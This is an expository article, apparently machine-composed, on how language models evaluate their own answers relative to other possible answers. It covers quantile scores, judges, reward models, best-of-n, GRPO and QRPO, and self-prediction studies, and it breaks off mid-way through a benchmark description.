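# Can language models judge how good their own answers are compared with the other answers they could give?

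## What does it mean to judge an answer against other possible answers?

Researchers call a language model's judgment of its own answer self-evaluation. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give many answers of varying quality to the same prompt. A model that could tell where one of its answers falls in that range could also tell when another attempt would probably be better. Researchers have mostly studied self-evaluation on questions with known answers, such as trivia and arithmetic. They know less about it on tasks without an answer key, such as writing or planning.

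### How one prompt yields many answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the logits into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next step. The probability of a whole answer y = (y₁, …, y_T) to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities along the way:

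p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The response distribution is the set of all answers the model could give to the prompt, each with the probability that the model gives it. Each token depends on the ones before it, so sampling one different token near the start can change the rest of the answer.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. In the notation of *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute* (Manvi, Singh and Ermon, 2024), a token with logit z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/γ), where γ is the temperature. If the only two candidate tokens have logits 2 and 1, the software picks the likelier one about 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the likelier token's probability approaches 100%.

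Language models often give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, which should produce only one. In a test described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because computers round as they add, so a sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and that order varied with how many requests the server was handling at once. When the engineers kept the order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical.

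Users cannot always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error. A response distribution therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the settings, and the provider may control some of those settings.

These distributions tend to be lopsided. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated 1.1 million poems with 16 models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". The most frequent 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all rhyming pairs used, depending on the model. In a small collection of published human poems, the figure was about 12%, though that collection has a different mix of forms and is only a rough baseline. Yet each model also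 rhymed thousands of different words. The pattern holds for very short answers too. When Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, asked GPT-5.5 to name a random city, it nearly always gave Valparaíso, Chile. Someone who samples once will most likely see a stock answer, and may never see the rarer ones, good or bad.

### What "7 out of 10" leaves out

Suppose someone opening a bakery asks a model for a name. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the model only ever gives one of five names. The owner thinks them over and rates each one.

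| Name | How often the model gives it | Owner's rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet Delights | 40% | 4 |
| The Daily Loaf | 30% | 5 |
| Golden Crust | 15% | 6 |
| Flour & Salt | 10% | 7 |
| Second Rise | 5% | 9 |

The model answers "Flour & Salt", which the owner rates 7. Only one new attempt in twenty would produce a name the owner likes better, so there is little point in asking again. If two of the frequencies were swapped, so that the model said "Second Rise" 40% of the time and "Sweet Delights" 5%, "Flour & Salt" would still be a 7, but two attempts in five would beat it. The quantile score captures this difference, which the rating alone does not. It is the share of possible answers that are no better than the given one, which is 95% in the original case and 60% after the swap.

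The owner's ratings are the quality function here, meaning whatever assigns each answer its true worth for the purpose at hand. For a sum, it is an answer key, and for a computer program it might be a suite of tests. Those tasks are verifiable, which means that a rule, a test or a proof settles whether an answer is right. Naming a bakery is instead an open-ended task. Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that in creative writing, dialogue or planning, whether an answer is valid depends on context and is often a matter of degree.

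### Better than which answers?

A quantile score ranks an answer against a reference distribution, which is a set of possible answers and their probabilities. People who call an answer "good for a model" or "as good as it gets" often don't say which distribution they mean, and there are at least three candidates.

One set of possible answers is the model's own response distribution, as in the table. This distribution helps determine whether to try again and shows how much choice a user has. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a study of marketing prompts for brands, collected ten independent answers from each model to each prompt for this reason. A model that produces one strong idea and nine near-copies of it gives a marketing team little choice, and a rating of the strong idea alone would not show that.

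The same answer can have a very different quantile score when the reference distribution comes from people or other models. Say the bakery owner also asks ten friends who know the street, and prefers seven of their suggestions to "Flour & Salt". The name then has a quantile score of 95% among the model's answers but 30% among the friends'. Something similar happened in an experiment by Manvi and colleagues. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to evaluate its own answers, had it generate 16 per prompt, and kept the one it scored highest (best-of-n, with n = 16). If the scoring was any good, the selected answer was near the top of what the small model could produce. But against answers from the larger GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of user instructions, its win rate was only 34%, up from 21% without the selection.

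It also matters whether the other answers come from people or from models. Models' answers resemble one another, so an answer that is ordinary among models could be unusual among people, or the reverse. Matthews and Hamilton print two haiku on incarceration, written by models from different developers, that begin "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine". *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared one-word answers from 105 models in 96 categories. Among models with openly published training stages, it traced most of the drift towards the common answers to supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which developers train a model on example responses. But the resemblance has limits. Gemma 3 models used the word "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%.

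The remaining option is to compare an answer with the acceptable set, which contains every answer that meets the task's requirements, whether or not anyone would think of it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues measure a model against this set with two quantities. Validity is the total probability that the model gives an acceptable answer. Diversity is e^H / |V|, where |V| is the number of acceptable answers and H is the entropy of the model's distribution over them, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. For the five bakery names in the table, H is about 1.39 and e^1.39 is about 4, so the model behaves roughly as if it were choosing evenly among four names. If 400 names would meet the owner's requirements, its diversity is about 1%. The definition treats all acceptable answers as equally good, which suits a request for random digits better than a request for a bakery name, where the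 main question is which acceptable name is best. An answer can also rank first among the model's own answers without being acceptable. If other bakeries in town already used all five names, "Second Rise" would still be the model's best suggestion, but the owner could not use it.

### Judges and reward models

Asking the owner to rate every answer is slow, so researchers usually use a program instead. One such program is a judge, a language model that they prompt to score or compare answers. The judge's verdict is sampled from a distribution of possible verdicts. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that averaging over this distribution works better than taking the most likely verdict.

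A reward model is a model trained to give answers a numerical score that stands in for human preference. The usual training data are pairs of answers to one prompt, with a label for the preferred one, and the usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the score. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt would change no prediction. Because training depends only on these differences, a reward of 7 on its own is as uninformative as the bakery owner's 7.

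A judge can score one answer alone (pointwise) or choose the better of two (pairwise). Pointwise scores bunch together. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges separately score the answers in a dataset of pairs, where one answer in each pair is marked as preferred. On a ten-point scale, some strong judges averaged between 7 and 8 even for the rejected answers. The researchers attribute this to most answers looking good in isolation. The scores were also unstable. In ten repeated runs, even the steadiest judges gave their most frequent score only 70% to 80% of the time.

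Seeing two answers side by side helps a judge tell them apart, at least if the judge is capable. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs by scoring each answer separately (pointwise) and by comparing the two directly (pairwise). Pointwise scoring produced ties in 59.8% of the pairs, and pairwise judging in 3.9%. When the pointwise scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, pairwise judging picked that answer 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could evidently detect many differences that did not show in its pointwise scores. *Who can we trust?* (2026) likewise describes pairwise comparison as generally more stable than absolute scoring and closer to human judgment.

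But a forced choice can also create a difference where there is hardly any. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two smaller judges scored pairs of answers almost equally, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten. They still picked winners when asked to compare the answers, but often changed their pick when asked again. This fits reasonably well with Landesberg's test, where GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66% on pairs of nearly equal quality to 94% on pairs far apart. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents cases in which the answer with the lower score wins the direct comparison, or in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the comparisons give no ranking.

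Pairwise judging cannot replace pointwise scoring everywhere. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that grade human-written mathematics, points out that marking a student's solution requires an absolute score. A single comparison also shows only how an answer fares against one competitor, not where it falls in the distribution of possible answers. The result for an answer that scores 7 may depend on whether it was compared with "Sweet Delights" or "Second Rise".

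### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination and calibration are two properties of an evaluator that are easy to confuse. Discrimination is how well the evaluator's scores separate better answers from worse ones, regardless of the scale of the scores. For right and wrong answers, the common measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model assigns a 70% chance of being right to each answer in a large set, about 70% of those answers are right.

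If half of 100 answers are right, a model that assigns every answer a 50% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its probabilities don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that assigns 99% to each right answer and 95% to each wrong one has an AUROC of 1, but the model is very overconfident.

Real models show milder versions of the same split. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a model on trivia to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, then tested it on arithmetic. It had an excellent AUROC of 0.928 there, but its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.194, not much better than the 0.25 from always guessing 50%. Training on more kinds of task, including arithmetic, cut the Brier score to 0.042, while the AUROC,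 which had little room to rise, reached 0.987. They also found that models fine-tuned on human preferences looked badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this. Changing the temperature never alters which option a model ranks first, so the ordering had already been intact.

Picking the best of several answers requires only that the judge put them in the right order. Landesberg gives the example of four candidates with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that scores them all equally leaves the choice to chance, for an expected quality of about 0.74. A judge that scores them all far too low, but in the right order, would still pick the best one. Deciding whether an answer is safe to rely on, however, requires calibrated scores.

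Discrimination can come from differences between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. Across 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47, but among answers to the same prompt the correlation was only 0.27. Much of the overall agreement came from recognising which prompts tend to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

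### Knowing what is good and knowing what else was possible

To judge an answer against the alternatives, a model needs some grasp of what makes an answer good (the quality function) and what other answers were available (the reference distribution). Kadavath and colleagues draw a related distinction between questions about the world, such as whether a proposed answer is true, and questions about the model, such as whether it will be able to answer. When the reference distribution is the model's own, the model needs knowledge about itself to know what other answers were available.

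A model can have one kind of knowledge without the other. A model that shared the bakery owner's taste exactly, but wrongly believed "Second Rise" was its usual answer, would rank "Flour & Salt" too low. A model that knew exactly which names it tends to give, but overrated sugary ones, would rank "Sweet Delights" first. A misplaced answer alone does not show which kind of knowledge was missing. An experimenter can partly find out by showing the model a sample of the alternatives, so that it only has to judge how good they are.

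## How is an answer's place among possible answers measured?

The quantile score, which was 95% for the bakery name "Flour & Salt", has an exact definition. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, write it as a probability:

q(x, y) = P( R(x, y′) ≤ R(x, y) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer being judged, y′ is a fresh answer from the reference distribution, and R is the quality function. The quantile score is the chance that y scores at least as high as y′ under R. In the experiments, R was a reward model's score or, for computer programs, the share of tests the program passed. Researchers have trained a model to predict the quantile score of its own answers.

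### Ten answers to one prompt

Suppose someone asks a model for a short speech for a colleague's retirement. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the model can give only ten different speeches, all equally likely, and that a reader scores each one out of 100.

| Speech | Mark | Quantile score | Quantile score with ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| B | 75 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
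| C | 66 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| D | 66 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| E | 60 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| F | 54 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| G | 51 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| H | 51 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| I | 45 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| J | 39 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Speech E has a quantile score of 0.6 because six of the ten speeches, including E itself, are no better than E. In the last column, each worse speech counts as one and each equal speech counts as half. Speech C is better than six speeches and equal to two (D and itself), so its score is (6 + 1)/10 = 0.7.

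The quantile scores average 0.57, and the scores in the last column average exactly 0.5. The difference comes entirely from ties. When answers are long and the quality function is finely graded, ties are rare and both averages are close to 0.5.

Without ties, the quantile scores of the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For example, an answer has a quantile score of 0.8 or less exactly when it falls in the bottom 80% of the distribution, and a random draw lands there 80% of the time. The same reasoning applies at every level, so score ranges of equal width are equally common.

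The model's quantile scores therefore average 0.5 on every prompt, easy or hard. If its speeches earned marks between 5 and 20 on one prompt and between 80 and 95 on another, their quantile scores would average 0.5 on both. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) justifies this by noting that a reward of 5.0 might be a spectacular success on a complex input and a mediocre result on an easy one. Because the quantile score removes the effect of a prompt's difficulty, an evaluator gets no credit for recognising which prompts tend to get good answers. Much of GPT-5's apparent skill in Landesberg's test came from recognising this.

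Ties matter most when answers are graded only as right or wrong. If 30% of a model's answers to an arithmetic problem are right, every right answer has a quantile score of 1.0 and every wrong one has 0.7, for an average of 0.79. If all the answers are wrong, they all score 1.0, because none is better than any other. Counting ties as half brings the average back to 0.5 in both cases, but an answer from an all-wrong set still gets the same score as one from an all-right set.

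### Win rates and best-of-n

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the win rate of any source of answers against the reference model equals the average score of the source's answers, when ties get half credit. An answer's half-credit score is the chance that it beats an answer drawn from the reference model, plus half the chance that the two tie. Averaging this score over all the answers that the source gives yields the win rate. A new model that always produced speech B would therefore have a win rate of 85% against the original model, and any model has a win rate of 50% against itself.

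The same mathematics limits how much best-of-n can achieve. Suppose we draw n + 1 answers, set one aside at random as the opponent, and keep the best of the other n. If there are no ties, each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best overall, so the opponent is the best with probability 1/(n + 1). Otherwise the selected answer wins. The win rate against a single sample is therefore n/(n + 1), which is 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 99% for n = 100. Going from one attempt to four adds 30 percentage points, while going from 16 to 100 adds about five.

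Ties push the win rate below this ceiling. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. With enough attempts, best-of-n always finds the good one, but the opponent has the same answer half the time, so the win rate never exceeds 75%. In general, if the best possible answer has probability ε, the win rate cannot exceed 1 − ε/2. For the ten speeches, that limit is 95%. With four attempts, the win rate is 79.3%, only slightly below 80%, because no single speech is common enough to cause many ties.

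The ceiling assumes that the answer is selected by the same standard used to judge the contest. Selecting with an imperfect evaluator raises the win rate less. The ceiling also applies only when the opponent is a single answer from the same model. There is no such formula for a different model, and the win rate against one can be far lower, as it was for the small Llama model against GPT-4.

Beirami and colleagues also analyse a procedure that keeps sampling until an answer passes a threshold, instead of drawing a fixed number of answers. If a share w of the model's answers would pass, the procedure takes 1/w attempts on average and has a win rate of 1 − w/2. Sampling until an answer is in the top tenth therefore takes ten attempts on average and wins 95% of the time, while best-of-10 wins 91%. The threshold procedure needs fewer attempts on average for the same win rate, but best-of-n departs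 less from the model's original distribution. The threshold procedure also works only if the evaluator can recognise a top-tenth answer without seeing nine others to compare it with.

### How many comparison answers are enough?

Real models can give far too many answers to list, so researchers estimate the quantile score from a sample. They draw n comparison answers, score them, and compute the share that are no better than the answer in question. Each comparison is like the toss of a coin that comes up heads with probability q. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre derive the typical error (the standard deviation of the estimate) as:

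√( q(1 − q) / n )

For an answer whose true quantile score is 0.9, the typical error is 0.075 with 16 comparison answers and 0.03 with 100. An estimate from 16 answers usually falls between about 0.82 and 0.98, which is enough to tell a good answer from a middling one. Halving the error takes four times as many comparison answers.

Someone deciding whether to try again needs to know the share of possible answers that are better, 1 − q. Beating an answer at q = 0.99 takes 100 new attempts on average, and beating one at 0.999 takes 1,000. An estimate from 100 comparison answers cannot distinguish these two cases. The error given by the formula shrinks as q approaches 1, but at q = 0.99 it is still 0.01, which is as large as the share of better answers.

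The rarer better answers are, the more comparison answers are needed to estimate their share. Estimating it to within about a fifth of its true value takes about 225 comparison answers when the share is 10%, 2,500 when it is 1%, and 25,000 when it is 0.1%.

When the sample is small, a very good answer often gets the same estimated quantile score as the best answer the model could give. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, calculate that an answer at q = 0.99 matches or beats all of 30 comparison answers with probability 0.74, in which case its estimated score is 1.0. *Compute Aligned Training* describes a formula that avoids scores of exactly 1. It ranks 25 answers to the same prompt from 0 to 24, adds one to each rank and divides by 26, so the best gets 0.96. This estimate is more cautious, but it still cannot distinguish a top-ranked answer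 at 0.97 from one at 0.999.

These figures assume that the scores rank the answers correctly. If the scores are unstable or bunched together, the estimate is less accurate than the formula implies. Adding more comparison answers will not fix the error if the judge consistently gives worse answers higher scores.

### How training already uses relative scores

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Since some prompts are harder than others, a raw score is a poor guide to which answers to encourage. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which accounts for this by comparing each answer with others to the same prompt. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) call group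 comparison the default way to fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning.

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average score from each one's score, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − average of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The ten speeches have an average mark of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, so speech A gets an advantage of +2.2, speech E gets 0 and speech J gets −1.4. An older approach trains a second model to predict how well the first will do on each prompt, but GRPO uses the group average instead. With GRPO, DeepSeekMath's 7-billion-parameter model rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

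Unlike a quantile score, an advantage reflects the relative sizes of the differences within a group. Speech A leads speech B by much more than B leads C, and their advantages reflect that. But dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall scale. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that in a group of eight, an answer barely ahead of seven equal ones gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as a single right answer among seven wrong ones. If the small lead is only scoring noise, the training strongly encourages an answer picked by luck. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division for this sort of reason.

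When all the answers in a group have the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) examines adding artificial wrong answers to a group of right ones. Adding one wrong answer to a group of eight right answers raises the advantage of each right answer from 0 to 0.33, and adding more raises it further, although the right answers are unchanged. The paper found that a larger advantage does not lead to better performance.

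Comparing answers within a group causes a different problem when the reward depends on the group. Gao and colleagues point out that win rates within a group always add up to the same total, so they don't show whether the whole group has improved. When the reward is for varied answers and there are two samples per prompt, GRPO gives both answers an advantage of zero, whether they are two different good answers or two copies of one. When the researchers used GRPO to train a model to match the range of human opinion on survey questions, the model converged on the majority answer and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected method, which credits each answer with what it adds to the group, cut the error to 0.08.

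Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), the method of Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, uses the quantile score itself as the reward. The training aims at a new distribution in which better answers are more likely:

new probability of y = (old probability of y) × e^(q/β) / Z

The number β controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With ordinary rewards, Z differs between prompts and can be almost impossible to estimate. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Quantile scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so Z is always β(e^(1/β) − 1) and doesn't need to be estimated. At β = 0.1, training starts by raising the probability of answers with a quantile score above about 0.77 and lowering the rest.

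QRPO raised the average share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems from 20.9% to 32.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 30.2% for DPO, a common method that learns from pairs of answers. The researchers estimated quantile scores roughly, using between 1 and 20 comparison answers per prompt. Some of their best chat results used only one, so every estimated score was either 0 or 1. The training answers in those cases came from a stronger model, and one comparison was enough to show that most of them were better than the answers of the model being trained. When the training answers came from the model being trained, more comparison answers steadily improved the results.

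Matrenok, Menet and colleagues use quantile scores to counter what they call sharpening, where reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on solutions it already finds easily. Before training, they use the starting model to generate a fixed bank of 30 answers per prompt. During training on programming problems, they compute each new answer's quantile score against the bank, then convert it into a reward that rises most steeply among the highest scores. The resulting models usually did slightly worse on a single attempt than models trained in the standard way, but better when they had many attempts. Generating the bank for 7,500 mathematics problems took half an hour, compared with 10 to 12 hours for one training run.

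A reward that rises steeply near the top also magnifies errors in the estimate. For a reward designed for the best of four attempts, the researchers calculate a typical error of 2.6% of the reward's range at q = 0.5 and 18% at q = 0.9. Because the bank stays the same throughout training, these errors do not average out.

### When an absolute score is better

An answer's quantile score changes with the temperature. If each of the five bakery names is a single token, halving the temperature raises the score of "Flour & Salt" from 95% to 99%, because the rare "Second Rise" becomes even rarer. Doubling the original temperature instead lowers the score to 89%. Rewording the prompt or updating the model can also change the score, so anyone who reports a quantile score needs to report the model, prompt and settings used.

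Training a model also changes the distribution of its answers. If the comparison answers always come from the current model, as in GRPO, the average relative score stays the same however much the model improves. Scores against a fixed bank of answers do rise as the model improves, but Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre note that quantile scores become less informative once a model has improved far beyond its reference, because nearly every answer then scores close to 1. They suggest updating the reference from time to time, but this makes scores from before and after an update hard to compare.

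An answer can also get a high relative score when every answer is bad, as in the case where other bakeries had taken all five names. *OR Else* (2026) explains that a positive advantage in GRPO indicates only that an answer scored above its group's average.

Quantile scores and win rates also ignore how much better one answer is than another. Suppose one model always gives answers worth 60 marks, while another gives answers worth 61 marks nine times in ten and 0 marks otherwise. The second model has a win rate of 90%, but its average mark is only 54.9. The lower average makes it worse only if the size of the gaps between marks is meaningful, and not just their order. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that often only the order is meaningful. When people only say which of two answers they prefer, a true numerical reward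 may not exist, and the win rate is the more natural measure.

The choice of measure can reverse a theoretical conclusion. Earlier work that measured expected reward found best-of-n suboptimal, while Sriraman and Block prove that it is optimal for the win rate if the number of attempts is well chosen. They also show that a reward model that misorders few pairs of answers can still lead to a large loss in expected reward, if the answers in those pairs differ greatly in reward.

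An absolute score is better for deciding whether an answer is good enough to use. For example, a patient asking about a drug dose needs a correct figure, and the best of ten wrong figures would not help. An absolute score is also better for comparing performance across prompts or tracking a model over time, provided that a given score always means the same level of quality. A quantile score is more useful for choices within one prompt, such as which answer to keep.

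Deciding whether another attempt is worthwhile takes both kinds of information. Someone who has speech E has a 40% chance that the next speech will be better, and the average gain is 6 marks, counting attempts that bring no improvement as zero. Someone who has speech B has a 10% chance and an average gain of 1.8 marks. If speech A were worth 76 marks instead of 93, speech B's quantile score would still be 0.9, but the average gain from another attempt would fall to 0.1 marks.

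## Do models know what else could have been said?

A quantile score compares an answer with other answers the model could give. With sampling, the model generates more answers to the same prompt and an evaluator looks at them. With an internal estimate, the model sees only the answer in question and uses what it has learned to judge how that answer compares with others. A teacher makes an internal estimate when he reads one of a student's essays and says "she can do better than this".

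### What each method costs and where it can fail

Sampling more answers takes longer. *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026) measured this on trivia questions. One answer took about 1.6 seconds, while drawing and summarising ten answers took 3.7 seconds, and 20 took 4.5. The extra time is small for trivia, but generating ten extra versions of a long report or a large program could take far more time and computing than the first version was worth.

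Sampling can also miss rare answers. In the bakery example, ten samples have a 60% chance of missing the best name, "Second Rise", and 16 samples have a 44% chance.

Samples from a model can also represent people's answers poorly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models gave the same output to repeated requests, whatever the temperature or the wording of the prompt. Asking the same models to describe the whole range of people's answers at once cut the error against human survey data by more than half. An internal estimate can therefore be more accurate than sampling when the reference distribution is people's answers. The repetition isn't an error when the reference distribution is the model's own answers, because the repeated output is what the model would give.

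An internal estimate takes little compute, since the model only has to write a number or a short description. But if the estimate is wrong, there is no record to inspect for the cause. It may leave out some alternatives or misstate how likely others are.

### Describing the whole distribution

Kirchhof and colleagues tested whether a model can summarise the answers it might give and how likely each one is. For example, when asked who Australia's first prime minister was, a model might give Edmund Barton a 70% chance and name two other candidates.

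To score a summary, the researchers draw 50 answers from the model. They then take a fresh answer, hide one word, and have a second model guess the word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. If the summary carries the same information as the answers, the two guesses should match. The score is the average distance between them:

score = average of W₁( p(hidden word | summary), p(hidden word | 50 answers) )

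W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one guess into the other. Lower scores are better. In 93% of pairs, the score ranked a good summary above one that left out some possibilities. It also agreed with the majority of human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with one another.

The researchers tested 20 models on factual questions. The table shows four of them, with scores multiplied by 1,000.

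| Model | Ordinary answer | Summary written directly | Summary after step-by-step reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

The summaries that the models wrote without samples were no closer to the real distribution than the ordinary answer, which mentions no alternatives, though a few of the smaller models gained a point or two. The ordinary answer is a strong baseline because it is the ideal summary whenever the model always gives the same answer, as Qwen2.5 72B did on half of the questions. But summaries of actual samples beat it, so there was room to improve. Models trained to reason did no better without samples. Training a model on 10,000 good summaries helped on the training questions but not on new ones.

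Qwen2.5 72B's summaries only weakly reflected the model's real uncertainty. They listed more than one possibility about 85% of the time when its samples disagreed, but also about two-thirds of the time when its samples all agreed.

Summaries written after step-by-step reasoning were still somewhat useful, since they included the correct answer 74% of the time, compared with 71% for ordinary answers. The models could list plausible answers, but these were often not answers they would have given.

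### Predicting one feature at a time

Other researchers have set an easier task than describing a whole distribution. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, had 15 models each list five words that they associate with a target word. In a separate session, without seeing its list, each model had to identify which of several words it had included. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 63% of the time. The models claimed to have listed many words that they had not. Ezra and colleagues compare the result with 50% for guessing, but most of the words the models were asked about were not on their lists, so a model that always answered "no" would also have beaten 50%.

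The models also predicted whether they would refuse a request and ranked four exam questions by how hard they would find them. On refusals, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 32%, though answers in the wrong format counted as errors. On difficulty, the larger models ordered about 70% of question pairs correctly and the smaller ones about 60%. Across the three tasks, o4-mini scored highest, at 73%. When the researchers asked each model to write a question it would probably get wrong, a Llama model proposed "What is the capital of France?", which it answered correctly.

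In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) correct for guessing by subtracting the score of a dummy predictor that uses only how often each outcome occurs. If a change to the prompt alters a model's answer 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time but gets a skill score of zero. They tested 18 models on nine tasks, with prompts from mathematics, coding, safety and social bias. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill score, 0.147.

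That number is hard to interpret. The scale runs up to 1, but a perfect predictor in the example above would score only 0.05, because the dummy predictor already does almost as well. On two of the nine tasks, though, the dummy predictor scores zero, so any success on those tasks counts fully as skill.

One of the tasks is close to what a quantile score requires. The model sees a prompt and estimates how often its answers would have a certain feature. In an example that Zeng and colleagues chose to illustrate a failure, Claude Opus 4.7 had to estimate how often its solution to a coding problem would call certain built-in functions, such as max(). It estimated 92%, but only one of five solutions did. Five is a small sample, but if the true rate were 92%, a result this low would occur in only about one in 5,000 such samples. The model had mentioned the alternative, a manual comparison, in its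 reasoning, but it misjudged how often it would use it.

Models also misjudged how they would react to a misleading detail. In a word problem about two people's weights, the correct total was 623 pounds. When the researchers added a note that gave one person's weight as a pound less than the problem implied, GPT-5.5 switched to 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. Both had predicted that the note would not change their answer.

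### Does a model know itself better than others do?

A model with special access to its own tendencies should predict its own behaviour better than another model can. The evidence is mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did better than other models fine-tuned to predict the same behaviour. The paper attributes this to the model's access to its own learned concepts, and does not take it as evidence that the model observes its own processing.

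Zeng and colleagues found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Reinforcement learning improved the average skill of all three models that they trained on a mixture of the tasks. But a trained Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the trained Llama model could. When Qwen was paired with OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the models did have an advantage in predicting themselves.

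*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) measured the correlation between models' predictions of their own behaviour and what they did. The correlation was 0.04 when models were given only an abstract description of the behaviour, 0.19 when they were given a record of their past behaviour, and 0.24 when they were given the exact test questions. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when it predicted other models' behaviour from the same records. This suggests that a scorer may depend more on a good record of past answers than on using the model that wrote them.

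### Judging an answer and listing all of them

The acceptable set, unlike the model's response distribution, does not depend on what the model tends to say. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) compares how well models judge whether a given answer belongs to this set with how well they list the answers in it.

Let V be all the candidate answers and S* the acceptable ones. In the judging task, the model sees one candidate and says whether it belongs to S*. In the enumerating task, it produces its own version of the set, Ŝ, which should match S*. The measure of success is F1:

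F1 = 2 × |Ŝ ∩ S*| / (|Ŝ| + |S*|)

The vertical bars denote the number of members in a set, and Ŝ ∩ S* is the set of answers in both Ŝ and S*. If ten answers are acceptable and a model lists six, of which four are right, its F1 is 2 × 4 / (6 + 10) = 0.5. A model can score badly by listing wrong answers (low precision) or by leaving out right ones (low recall). For judging, the same formula applies to the candidates the model accepts.

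A model cannot list every correct program, so for programming problems it writes tests instead. Ŝ is then the set of all programs that pass the tests.

Chen and colleagues did not want to rely on another language model's opinion of what is acceptable, so they built four kinds of task with an independent reference:

- **Words:** the model sees 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". A computer applies the rule, so the reference set is complete.
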